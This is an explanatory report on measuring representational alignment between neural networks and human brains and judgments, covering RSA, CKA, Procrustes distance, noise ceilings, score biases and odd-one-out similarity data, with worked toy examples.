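# Measuring representational alignment between neural networks and human cognition

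## What is being compared and why

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as an artificial neural network and a human brain, represent the same inputs in similar ways. Researchers measure it by presenting both systems with the same pictures or sentences and comparing either their internal activity or their judgments and mistakes. Because the subject spans psychology, neuroscience and machine learning, it has several names. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of all three fields, lists systems alignment, concept alignment and representational similarity among the terms for much the same thing.

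In AI safety, "alignment" usually means value alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what people want it to. A network could do well on representational alignment and badly on value alignment, and much of the dispute over these studies concerns how closely the two are related.

### Representations in networks and in brains

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the one before it. The list a layer computes for an input is that layer's representation of the input. The standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers of 768 units, so each input word yields 768 numbers at every layer.

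Neuroscientists describe a brain region in the same way. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat each neuron in a region as one dimension of a space. When a person looks at a picture, each neuron has some level of activity, and those levels together define one point in the space. A second picture gives a second point, and the positions of the points relative to one another characterise the region. No instrument records every neuron, so in practice each dimension is an electrode or a voxel, which is a small block of brain tissue in a scan.

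A toy case shows how two such systems can be compared at all. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) gives the example that a network's activity for "bicycle" should resemble its activity for "unicycle" more than its activity for "giraffe". Suppose that a layer has three units, that a scan covers four voxels, and that pictures of the three things produce these (invented) numbers:

| Picture | Network layer, 3 units | Brain region, 4 voxels |
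|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 5, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1, 3 |
| Unicycle | 4, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 2 |
| Giraffe | 0, 1, 5 | 0, 3, 1, 0 |

We can compare the distances within one column with those within the other. Subtracting one column from the other would be meaningless, because the lists differ in length and the first unit has no particular correspondence to the first voxel. In the network layer, the straight-line distance is 1.0 from bicycle to unicycle, 6.4 from unicycle to giraffe, and 7.1 from bicycle to giraffe. In the brain region, the same three distances are 1.4, 3.5 and 4.7. The order of the pairs from closest to farthest is the same in both.

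Three distances have only six possible orders, so agreement this good would occur by chance about one time in six. Real studies use many more pictures, and 96 pictures give 4,560 pairs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their tables of pairwise dissimilarities. The main alternative is an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain responses from a network's representations. Researchers test the model on inputs they did not use to fit it.

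Calling an activity pattern a "representation" is already an interpretation. Kriegeskorte and Kievit concede that if scientists could predict every neuron's response and behaviour too, they might not need the concept. A table of distances between activity patterns shows which pictures a brain region or network layer responds to differently, but not whether later stages use those differences.

### Three kinds of human data

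Similarity judgments are the oldest kind. In the version now common, a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) presents 4.70 million such choices, which 12,340 people made online about 1,854 objects. Asking about every possible trio once would take 1.06 billion choices, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the rest. The model has 66 dimensions, many of them easy to name, such as animal-related or colourful.

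Classification errors come from experiments in which people name what they see. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) showed pictures to 90 people in a darkened room for a fifth of a second each, and asked which of 16 categories, such as chair, dog or airplane, each picture belonged to. They collected 85,120 answers. They kept the flash short and followed it with a noise pattern to limit the brain's feedback processing, which would make comparison with one-pass networks difficult. Individual mistakes matter because two observers can be equally accurate but miss different pictures. If each is right 95 percent of the time, they will both be right on 90 percent of the pictures even if they never miss the same one. Error consistency, the usual measure, therefore counts only how often they are both right or both wrong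 beyond what their accuracies predict.

Brain recording methods differ in how precisely they measure activity in space and time. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It locates these changes to within two or three millimetres but blurs them over several seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the skull up to a thousand times a second, but can locate their source only to within several centimetres. Electrodes in or on the brain are precise in both space and time, but they require surgery, so the data come mostly from macaque monkeys and from patients who already have electrodes as part of their epilepsy treatment.

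Brain datasets tend to include many pictures but few participants. The fMRI part of THINGS-data covers 8,740 pictures and three participants, and the MEG part covers 22,448 pictures and four participants. A result can therefore hold firmly across objects even though it comes from only a few people.

Some studies now use several kinds of data together. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares its networks with human fMRI, macaque electrode recordings and human similarity judgments. Using several kinds is useful because they do not fully agree, even for people. In work that Kriegeskorte and Kievit review, both the inferior temporal cortex (IT, a late stage of visual processing) and people's explicit judgments separated animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies. The judgments also separated human from nonhuman and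 man-made from natural, distinctions that the brain data did not emphasise. Describing a network as "aligned with humans" is therefore incomplete without saying which human data the study used.

### The noise ceiling

A person's brain scan differs each time they look at the same picture, and no model can predict the part that changes at random. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach given the noise in the human data. Researchers usually compute it from repeated viewings of the same pictures. Hebart and colleagues repeated some pictures in every session and found that, after averaging over 12 repeats, up to 80 percent of the fMRI variation in early visual cortex and up to 70 percent of the MEG variation was explainable. The ceilings were lower for single viewings.

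Many papers divide a model's score by the ceiling, so a model that predicts 40 percent of the variation where 80 percent is explainable scores 50 percent. This keeps unexplainable variation from lowering the score, but the score may be high even when very little of the variation is explainable. Readers therefore need to know whether a percentage refers to all the variation or only to the explainable part.

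Researchers also choose what counts as noise. The 66-dimension model of the odd-one-out data predicts about 64 percent of choices it was not fitted to, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Hebart and colleagues calculated a ceiling of about 68 percent from differences between people, which leaves very little for the model to explain. But when they gave the same person the same trio again, the ceiling was about 86 percent, though this is probably somewhat generous because the repeat came only 16 to 20 trios later. A model can therefore come close to the limit for people in general and still miss much of how any one person groups things.

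### Out-of-distribution tests

Networks can match people on ordinary photographs by using shortcuts, which are patterns that happen to accompany the right answer in both the training and test pictures. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data, so many shortcuts stop working. The 17 picture sets that Geirhos and colleagues used include sketches, silhouettes, and images that combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. Twelve of the sets degrade photographs gradually, for example by adding more and more noise or blur.

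In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out that "out-of-distribution" refers to a model's training data and has no clear meaning for people, who learn from a lifetime of varied experience. They propose ranking distortions by how far human accuracy falls. Applying this ranking to human data from the Geirhos collection showed that people did not do significantly better than chance in 11 of 65 conditions. This is a practical problem because where people are guessing, there is no human pattern of errors for a model to share.

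The label is also imprecise for neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues' image sets are intended for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Some of the networks they tested were trained on hundreds of millions of images, which quite likely included many sketches.

### Shared concepts, shared generalization, shared goals

Discussions of these results often conflate three claims about a model: that it has the same concepts as people, that it generalizes as they do, and that it has the same goals.

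A network has the same concepts as people if it treats the same things as alike and the same things as different. Similarity judgments and comparisons of representations test this most directly. A network generalizes as people do if it extends what it has learned to unfamiliar cases the way a person would, including making the same mistakes. Out-of-distribution tests are the natural evidence for this, because a network and a person can agree on familiar cases for different reasons. Xu and colleagues note that texture and shape usually go together in images, so a network that relies on texture and a person who relies on shape can give the same answers until they are tested on images where the two cues don't match.

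Similar representations do not imply similar goals. A toxicologist and a poisoner, for example, may have nearly identical concepts of a lethal dose. None of the human data described above records what people want, so no score computed from them measures value alignment.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that what a person values depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by watching what they do, and shows that ignoring a person's concepts can lead to systematic errors about their values. In a hypothetical example, a system with no concept of a flowerbed might watch someone walk around one and conclude that the person enjoys long routes. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader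 case that work on shared concepts has to come before any attempt to align values. If this is right, shared concepts are necessary for value alignment, but they may not be sufficient.

This report uses "representational alignment" to mean similarity between two systems' representations. *Towards Integrated Alignment* uses the term more broadly, for checking whether a model's internal activity matches a set of "expectations and preferences", and so depends on what people want.

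### Why AI safety researchers care

Some safety researchers expect that a network trained on human text and photographs will learn to categorise things roughly as people do, and so will apply instructions to new situations roughly as people would. A related conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that the world lends itself to certain simple summaries that most capable minds will find. According to AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis*, alignment "could be dramatically simplified" if the hypothesis is true, because a powerful AI would use concepts that people can understand.

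Others expect AI systems to have alien concepts. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes an extreme case where human concepts cannot be faithfully translated into the system's internal terms. Full value alignment would then be impossible, because the system could not express human values in those terms.

Similarity scores are indirect evidence in this dispute. Most of the data concern recognisable objects, or people reading and listening to stories, whereas the concepts that matter most for safety include harm, consent and honesty. The worry is also about systems much more capable than most of the networks in these studies.

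There is also a more practical reason for the comparison. Lampinen and Greff (2025) report in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, a Google DeepMind post, that reorganising a vision model's representations to be more like those of humans can make the model more robust and reliable.

### A short history

Psychologists were turning similarity judgments into spatial maps in the 1960s, and by 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman were comparing one set of similarity relations with another. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues applied the idea to brain data in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). As in the toy example above, nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which channel of a recording, so they compared tables of dissimilarities instead. By 2025 the paper had over 3,300 citations, according to *The topology of representational geometry*.

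Deep networks entered this comparison in 2014 with *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. Yamins, Hong and colleagues tested thousands of candidate networks and found that those that recognised objects better also better predicted recordings from 168 sites in monkey IT. They then built a stronger network, trained only for recognition, that predicted 48.5 percent of the explainable variation, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. They used brain data only to fit the regression from network to neurons, not to train the network.

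In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) used RSA to compare 37 model representations with human fMRI and monkey recordings. A deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs came closest. None of its layers reached the noise ceiling for the human data until the researchers recombined its features to sharpen divisions such as animate versus inanimate. They could not estimate a ceiling for the monkey data because there were only two monkeys.

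Work on language began about as early, with small recurrent networks, and grew once large pretrained language models appeared. Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing (in the brain)*, compared BERT and three other models with fMRI recordings of eight people and MEG recordings of three, all reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time. They used the brain recordings to interpret the networks, which reverses the usual aim. They also warned that ranking different networks by such scores is misleading, since each may organise its information differently. Brain-Score, a benchmark platform for comparing models with brains, ranks networks this way. Gauthier and Levy (2019), in *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, tracked how the match to fMRI changed as they trained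 models on different tasks, and concluded that fMRI may reveal little about fine points of syntax.

The field is now large. The organisers of the *Representational Alignment (Re-Align)* workshop counted 688 papers on these topics among the 2026 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that hosts the workshop, up from 443 in 2025 and 303 in 2024. A good part of the rise comes from the conference's own rapid growth. For its third edition, Re-Align moved its focus from how to measure alignment to what one can conclude from observing it.

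This report groups studies by design because a correlation between tables of distances, a shared mistake and a successful prediction of brain activity support different conclusions. The next section covers the measures and the ways they mislead. Separate sections then cover similarity judgments, errors on unfamiliar images, the brain's visual system and its language network. Later sections cover the effects of model size and training, whether AI models are converging on one another, and experiments that deliberately change a model's similarity to people. The remaining sections cover goals, the views of safety researchers, and what the evidence supports.

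## How measures of representational geometry work and where they mislead

Representational geometry is the arrangement of a system's responses to different inputs as points in a space, with some points close together and others far apart. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than thirty ways to turn two such arrangements into one similarity score. The four described here are among the most widely used.

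### Representational similarity analysis step by step

RSA starts from both systems' responses to the same n inputs, as in the bicycle, unicycle and giraffe table in the previous section. For each system separately, the researcher computes how dissimilar the responses are for every pair of inputs. The researcher can use the straight-line distance from that section or correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between the two lists of numbers. If a picture of a dog produces the same pattern of activity as a picture of a cat, only twice as strong, the correlation distance is zero even though the straight-line distance is not.

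The dissimilarities form a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix, with a row and a column for each input. The diagonal is zero because no input differs from itself. The matrix is symmetric, so the upper triangle holds one value for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n inputs. The last step is to list the upper triangles of the two matrices in the same order and correlate them, often with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the ranks of the values.

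Take four inputs: a dog, a cat, a car and a truck. They form six pairs, with these (invented) dissimilarities:

| Pair | System A | Rank in A | System B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–cat | 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Car–truck | 0.15 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Cat–car | 0.70 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Dog–car | 0.75 | 4 | 0.55 | 4 |
| Cat–truck | 0.80 | 5 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Dog–truck | 0.85 | 6 | 0.65 | 6 |

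The systems rank the pairs identically except that the two closest pairs swap places. For m pairs without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6S/(m(m² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here m is 6 and two pairs differ by one rank each, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94.

The score is high, but it uses only the ranks of the distances, so it does not reflect an obvious difference between the systems. In system A the dog is more than seven times as far from the car as from the cat, while in system B it is less than twice as far.

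RSA also discards all information about individual units. When dissimilarity is measured as straight-line distance, rotating the whole cloud of points doesn't change any of the dissimilarities. A rotation can spread a distinction carried by one unit alone across thousands of units, so RSA gives the same result for both arrangements.

### CKA, Procrustes distance and shared neighbours

Linear CKA begins by subtracting from each unit its average response over all the inputs. It then compares inputs by their inner product, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives each system a square table of similarities, and CKA measures how well the two tables match. If X and Y are the centred responses, with one row per input and one column per unit, the score is

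CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. For the bicycle, unicycle and giraffe table it is 0.97.

Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either cloud of points does not change CKA, but stretching a cloud in one direction only does, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić note in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). CKA is formally equivalent to RSA once RSA includes a centring step, as the neuroscientist Alex Williams points out in *Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter.

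Procrustes distance compares the clouds of points themselves instead of tables derived from them. It rotates and reflects one cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other, and then reports the distance that remains:

P(X, Y) = min over rotations and reflections R of ‖X − YR‖.

If one system has fewer units, researchers pad its responses with zeros. After centring, the distance does not depend on either cloud's position or orientation. If researchers also rescale both clouds to the same size, it does not depend on overall scale either. It is also a distance in the strict sense, so two systems that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. Williams values this property because it lets researchers place many brain regions and networks on one map.

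The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only local information. For each input, one lists the k other inputs closest to it in each system and calculates the fraction that appears in both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs. With k = 1, the systems in the table above get the maximum score of 1, because in both, the dog and the cat are each other's nearest neighbour, and so are the car and the truck. Moving the vehicles much farther from the animals would not change the score.

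That insensitivity can be an advantage. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) uses the ranks of neighbours because a network may arrange its inputs along a curved surface, and CKA measures correspondences that a linear transformation could express.

| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | What it therefore cannot detect |
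|---|---|---|
| RSA with ranks | Any change that keeps the order of the pairwise dissimilarities | How much farther apart one pair is than another; which units do the work |
| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling | Which units do the work |
| Procrustes distance | Shifts, rotations and reflections, plus uniform scaling after normalising | Which units do the work |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Any change that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours | Actual distances; the order of neighbours within the list; how distant groups lie relative to one another |

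All four measures are symmetric, so comparing a network with a brain gives the same result as comparing the brain with the network. For Procrustes distance, this applies to the raw distance, before any conversion to a similarity score. Regression-based brain scores, covered in the section on the visual brain, run in one direction only. A network may predict a brain region well even though the region predicts the network badly.

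### What a linear readout could decode

Geometry matters mainly if it constrains what the rest of a system can do with a representation. A simple model of the next layer or brain region is a linear readout, which multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds the results. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) uses this model to show what several measures have in common.

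Linear CKA can be interpreted by comparing what can be read out from two systems. A target assigns a number to every input, such as 1 for animals and 0 for vehicles. For each target, researchers find the best readout from each system and multiply the two sets of outputs input by input to measure how far they agree. They then average this agreement over many targets. If the target values are uncorrelated across inputs and have equal variance, and fitting the readout penalises large weights, the normalised average is exactly linear CKA.

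If the penalty instead falls on the readout's activity, regardless of the size of its weights, the average equals a score from canonical correlation analysis (CCA). This older method treats two representations as the same if an invertible linear transformation turns one into the other. Choosing between CKA and CCA therefore means choosing which information counts as easy to use. A distinction that changes activity only slightly needs large weights to read out, so it contributes little to CKA, but it contributes as much as any other distinction to CCA.

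Procrustes distance is stricter than either. Harvey and colleagues prove that, after suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance between two systems guarantees a small average difference between their readouts. The reverse holds only when the differences between the two similarity tables lie in a few dimensions. When the differences spread over many dimensions, the readouts can agree fairly well on average even though the Procrustes distance is large.

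This interpretation of CKA is clear, but it may be weaker than users want. The average includes arbitrary targets, so one that assigns random numbers to pictures counts as much as one that separates animals from vehicles. Two systems can have a high average and still disagree about a distinction that someone cares about. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a hypothesis about a specific target could compare readouts for that target alone. They also give formulas for the targets on which two systems agree most and least.

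Two systems can agree perfectly on what is decodable and still encode it differently. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, using networks that classify handwritten digits. They added a term to the training objective that changed how the units formed functional groups. RSA, CKA and a Procrustes score did not change significantly, but the altered networks differed from the originals in which parts of the input drove their answers, how their units connected to one another, and how well they handled out-of-distribution inputs. The last difference matters most for comparisons with people, because it concerns behaviour. The task was very simple, so it remains unclear how often this happens in large networks.

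### Why unrelated systems can score well above zero

For most real data, two unrelated systems get a CKA above 0, so a score of 0.4 can't be read as moderate similarity. Gröger and colleagues show that the score unrelated systems get, called the null baseline, rises with layer width, the number of units in a layer.

Suppose two systems each have d units, and every response is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, so the true similarity is zero. The numerator of CKA is, up to a constant that cancels, the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in one system and every unit in the other. The square of a covariance estimated from n inputs averages 1/(n − 1), and there are d² pairs of units, so the numerator averages d²/(n − 1). The denominator is the product of the Frobenius norms of the two systems' own covariance matrices. If n is large, each matrix is close to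 the d × d identity, whose norm is √d, so the denominator is close to d. CKA therefore averages about d/(n − 1), or roughly d/n.

The approximation works when d is much smaller than n. In wider layers, chance covariances also enlarge the denominator, and the baseline is closer to d/(n + d). A layer of 768 units, the width of standard BERT, would score about 0.43 against an unrelated layer of the same width on 1,024 inputs. Units in real networks tend to vary together, which lowers both the effective number of dimensions and the baseline, so 0.43 is a high estimate for trained models.

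The bias persists even when two systems really are similar. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of representations whose true CKA can take any value between 0 and 1. They prove that with a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider. With very many random dimensions, all inputs are almost equally far from one another, so both systems have the same uninformative geometry and their measured CKA is high.

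The problem is easy to see in a very small sample, such as the three pictures in the bicycle table, which gave a CKA of 0.97. The three brain patterns can be matched to the pictures in six ways, only one of them correct, and the average CKA over all six is 0.51.

Brain studies are especially prone to bias in CKA. According to Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, they typically involve many more features than inputs, which makes standard CKA unreliable. The bias comes from the diagonal of the similarity tables. Each input has a large inner product with itself in any system, so the diagonals match regardless of what the systems represent. Debiased CKA sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the other entries. RSA leaves the diagonal out, and its average score over all possible mismatchings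 of inputs is exactly zero, though a single chance score can be far from zero when there are few inputs. Procrustes similarity, like CKA, has a baseline that depends on width.

By contrast, the expected neighbour score for two unrelated systems does not depend on the layer width d. Each of an input's k neighbours in one system has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the other, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. Researchers also choose k and can hold it constant across models, whereas the architecture fixes d.

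Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose measures whose baseline does not depend on the width of the representations or the number of inputs. Their triplet index is the share of comparisons of the form "is A closer to B than to C?" on which two systems agree. A quadruplet index does the same for "is A closer to B than C is to D?" Barring ties, unrelated systems agree half the time. Both indices also limit the effect of outliers, which can make two nearly identical representations look dissimilar under other measures. If 1 percent of the inputs have extreme values, the triplet index can change by at most about 0.03.

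### Searching for the best layer

A second bias comes from how researchers summarise a comparison. They don't know in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they commonly compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two networks with L₁ and L₂ layers have M = L₁ × L₂ pairs, and the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

Gröger and colleagues bound how far the highest chance score among M pairs is expected to exceed the mean. Suppose each pair's chance score has mean μ and an upper tail no heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability that a given score exceeds μ by t or more is then at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The probability that at least one of the M scores does so is at most M exp(−t²/2σ²), whether or not the pairs are independent. This bound is below 1 only when t exceeds σ√(2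 log M), so the expected maximum exceeds μ by at most an amount of order σ√(log M).

The inflation keeps growing, though slowly, as the number of layer pairs (M) increases. The value of √(2 log M) is about 3.2 for two 12-layer networks, which have 144 pairs, and about 3.9 for two 48-layer networks, which have 2,304. These are upper limits, and the real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other. In a simulation with random layers, the best CKA was still clearly higher for 128-layer networks than for two-layer networks. Larger models are usually both deeper and wider, so the two biases add up, and a plot of raw scores against model size can slope upward even if the representations have not changed.

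This practice is routine in brain research. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* uses RSA to compare brain scans with every layer of each model, keeps the layer with the largest absolute score in each scanning session, and then averages over sessions. The paper describes this as a way to capture alignment independently of model depth. This procedure avoids penalising a deep model for having many irrelevant layers, but it also gives the model more chances at a high score. Averaging over sessions does not remove this advantage, because the layer has already been selected within each session. The size of the advantage depends on how noisy single-session scores are.

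### Correcting the scores by shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct both biases with one procedure. They compute the score as usual, then shuffle the inputs in one system and compute it again. After the shuffle, one system's response to the dog might be paired with the other's response to the truck. Shuffling preserves the width, the number of inputs and the distribution of responses, and breaks only the correspondence between the systems. In their experiments, they repeat the shuffle 200 times to see what scores arise without that correspondence.

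The threshold τ is the score that only 5 percent of the results exceed, counting the original among them. The corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original falls below the threshold. A CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.27, and a perfect score stays at 1.

For a best-layer score, each shuffle has to repeat the search for the best layers. The researcher applies the same reordering to all layers of one network, then again takes the highest score over all pairs of layers. Correcting each pair separately and then picking the best leaves the score partly inflated.

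In the four-input example, even a Spearman correlation of 0.94 would fail this test at the usual 5 percent level. There are 24 ways to assign system B's four responses to the dog, cat, car and truck, and two of them give a correlation of 0.94 or more: the correct one, and the one that swaps the dog with the truck and the cat with the car. The chance of doing this well at random is therefore 2 in 24, or about 8 percent.

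In simulations using unrelated data, with 128 to 4,096 inputs and up to 2,048 units, raw scores rose with the ratio of units to inputs (d/n), while corrected scores stayed at zero. For CKA, the corrected scores closely matched those from the debiased formula. Shuffling has the advantage of working for any measure without a new derivation. When applied to earlier evidence that AI models are converging on one another, it removed most of the trend in CKA but left the trend in shared neighbours, a result that a later section examines.

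The correction assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a set contains ten photographs of each of a hundred objects, shuffling single photographs breaks up groups that belong together, so the researcher should shuffle whole groups instead. More fundamentally, the test only rules out the possibility that the two systems are unrelated. With enough pictures, any two systems that separate animals from vehicles would pass it, however differently they do so.

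### How the choice of inputs affects RSA

A score well above chance can still mislead about why two systems agree. *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows that RSA can give networks built to classify images by a shortcut scores as high as those of normal networks.

They first trained a standard image classifier on ten categories of small photographs and measured how far apart it placed the categories. They then trained another copy on the same photographs with one pixel altered in each, at a position that indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the first network. The second network learned to rely completely on the pixel, classifying perfectly when it was present and at chance when it was absent.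 On images that contained the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was close to the score between two normally trained networks.

Other networks relied on the pixel just as heavily, but their pixel positions did not follow the first network's geometry, and their scores were much lower. So the high score came from the layout of the pixels, which happened to match the layout of the categories.

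The same approach worked with brain data. Dujmović and colleagues took images that other researchers had shown to macaques and added a small patch to each. They positioned the patches so that the distances between them followed the distances between the monkeys' recorded responses to the images in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Networks that relied only on the patch matched the recordings as well as networks trained normally on photographs did.

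The pixel positions in these experiments came from the geometry they were meant to imitate, so the match could have been built in. The last study removes much of this concern. It used a well-known set of pictures that divides into animate and inanimate things, then humans and animals, then faces and bodies. The researchers placed pixels according to that hierarchy alone, with animate categories toward the bottom of the image, for example, and faces near other faces. A network trained on these pixels correlated with human IT as strongly as a network trained on natural images did. With pixels in random positions, the correlation was significantly lower.

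The hierarchy makes this result relevant to ordinary research. Dogs and cats are more like each other than like airplanes in shape, colour and texture, so any one of these features could produce a similar table of dissimilarities. Dujmović and colleagues suggest that this may explain why networks that classify largely by texture score well when compared with the human visual system, which relies mostly on shape, but they do not show that it explains any particular published case.

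Changing the pictures exposes the problem, since all the pixel networks scored low on images without the pixel. Shuffling the inputs would miss it. The correspondence between the pixel network and the brain is real in the sense that it depends on matching the right pictures, so the score would still be well above the shuffled scores. Testing for texture or colour in the same way is harder because almost every photograph contains them. It requires images in which features that normally occur together appear separately.

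An RSA score therefore depends on the inputs as well as the two systems being compared. Dujmović and colleagues demonstrate this with two formulas, one based on the distance between points and the other on the angle between them. The formulas produce highly correlated geometries when the points form two suitably placed clusters, but not when they are arranged in another way. Dujmović and colleagues also cite Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who tested the familiar finding that early layers of a network resemble early stages of the visual system and late layers resemble late stages. The pattern did not appear for some natural and artificial images.

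How damaging this is depends partly on how one defines a representation. Some philosophers hold that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations in the same system. On that view, two systems with the same geometry have the same representations, even if one of them responds only to a pixel. Most neuroscientists and psychologists want to know which features of the world a system responds to, and for them the pixel network is a serious counterexample. Dujmović and colleagues do not reject RSA. A correct model of the brain has to reproduce the brain's geometry, so a low score is much stronger evidence against a model than a high score is for it.

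### When the measures disagree

Different measures give different scores for the four-input example, and all of the scores are correct. The mutual nearest-neighbour score, using one neighbour per input, is 1, and so is the triplet index. RSA gives 0.94. The quadruplet index is only 0.67, not far above its chance level of 0.5, because the two systems disagree on one of the three comparisons between separate pairs.

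The same happens with real data, and it affects which model ranks highest. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, compared recurrent networks that had learned tasks with electrode recordings from nonhuman primates. The measures they tried differed on which networks were most similar to the recordings, and even on whether the networks were more or less similar than two reference points, which the researchers made by modifying the neural data and comparing it with the original. Published studies had used all of these measures to compare models with brains.

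Cloos and colleagues also generated artificial data and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity score. They found that what counts as a good score depends on both the measure and the dataset. Without more information, we therefore cannot tell whether a CKA of 0.8 in one study indicates closer alignment than a CKA of 0.7 in another, even after correcting for width.

Gröger and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Soni, Srivastava and colleagues as evidence that the choice of measure can greatly change which models seem most brain-like. They cite similar conclusions from Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, whose *ReSi* (2024) is a benchmark for testing the measures. Results differ partly because the measures have different invariances. A network with the right neighbours but the wrong large-scale layout will score well on a measure that compares neighbours and badly on one that compares overall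 layout.

The Brain-Score platform combines scores by taking a simple average over its benchmarks. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) tried other methods and found that the choice of method can influence the conclusions. In a simple average, the score that varies most between models has the most influence on the ranking, even if it is not the most informative.

There are two main proposals for handling disagreement between measures. Williams argues in The Transmitter that researchers should report several measures and stop ranking models on a single leaderboard. This makes the disagreement visible but does not settle it. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging the measures against an outside standard, behavior. If two systems behave differently, a good measure should show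 that their representations differ too.

The standard is attractive, particularly to anyone who wants to predict a model's behaviour from a similarity score, but it assumes that representation and behaviour are closely linked. The link is looser than one might expect. Harvey and colleagues mention earlier work in which recurrent networks with different architectures solved the same task with similar dynamics but different geometry. Umar and Laio trained identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same problem. Cleaner data consistently made the networks' representations more alike, but more data did not always do so. Similarity was lowest near the point where a network has just enough capacity to fit its training examples exactly. Networks that performed better on new data did not necessarily have more similar representations.

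## Human similarity judgments compared with model representations

Because representations and behaviour do not always match, many researchers start from behaviour and infer a representation that would explain it. Their main tool is the odd-one-out task, in which picking one object out of three implies that the other two are the most similar pair. Participants don't have to interpret a rating scale, so answers from thousands of people are easier to combine than ratings would be.

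In odd-one-out tasks, some trios are much easier to judge than others. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) give cat, dog and candelabra as a trio with an obvious answer, and knife, table and candelabra as one without.

### From choices to dimensions

Most of this work uses the objects and human choices in THINGS-data, which cover less than half a percent of the possible trios. The statistical model that predicts the rest is an embedding, which gives every object a weight on each of several dozen dimensions. To get the similarity S of two objects, they multiply the two weights on each dimension and add up the products. For objects i, j and k, the probability that a person picks k as the odd one out is then

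P(k) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)).

Suppose there were only two dimensions, metallic and furnishing-related, and the knife had (invented) weights of 1.5 and 0, the table 0 and 1.4, and the candelabra 1 and 0.8. The similarity is 1.5 for knife and candelabra, 1.12 for table and candelabra, and 0 for knife and table. The formula gives a 52 percent chance that someone picks the table as the odd one out, 36 percent for the knife and 12 percent for the candelabra.

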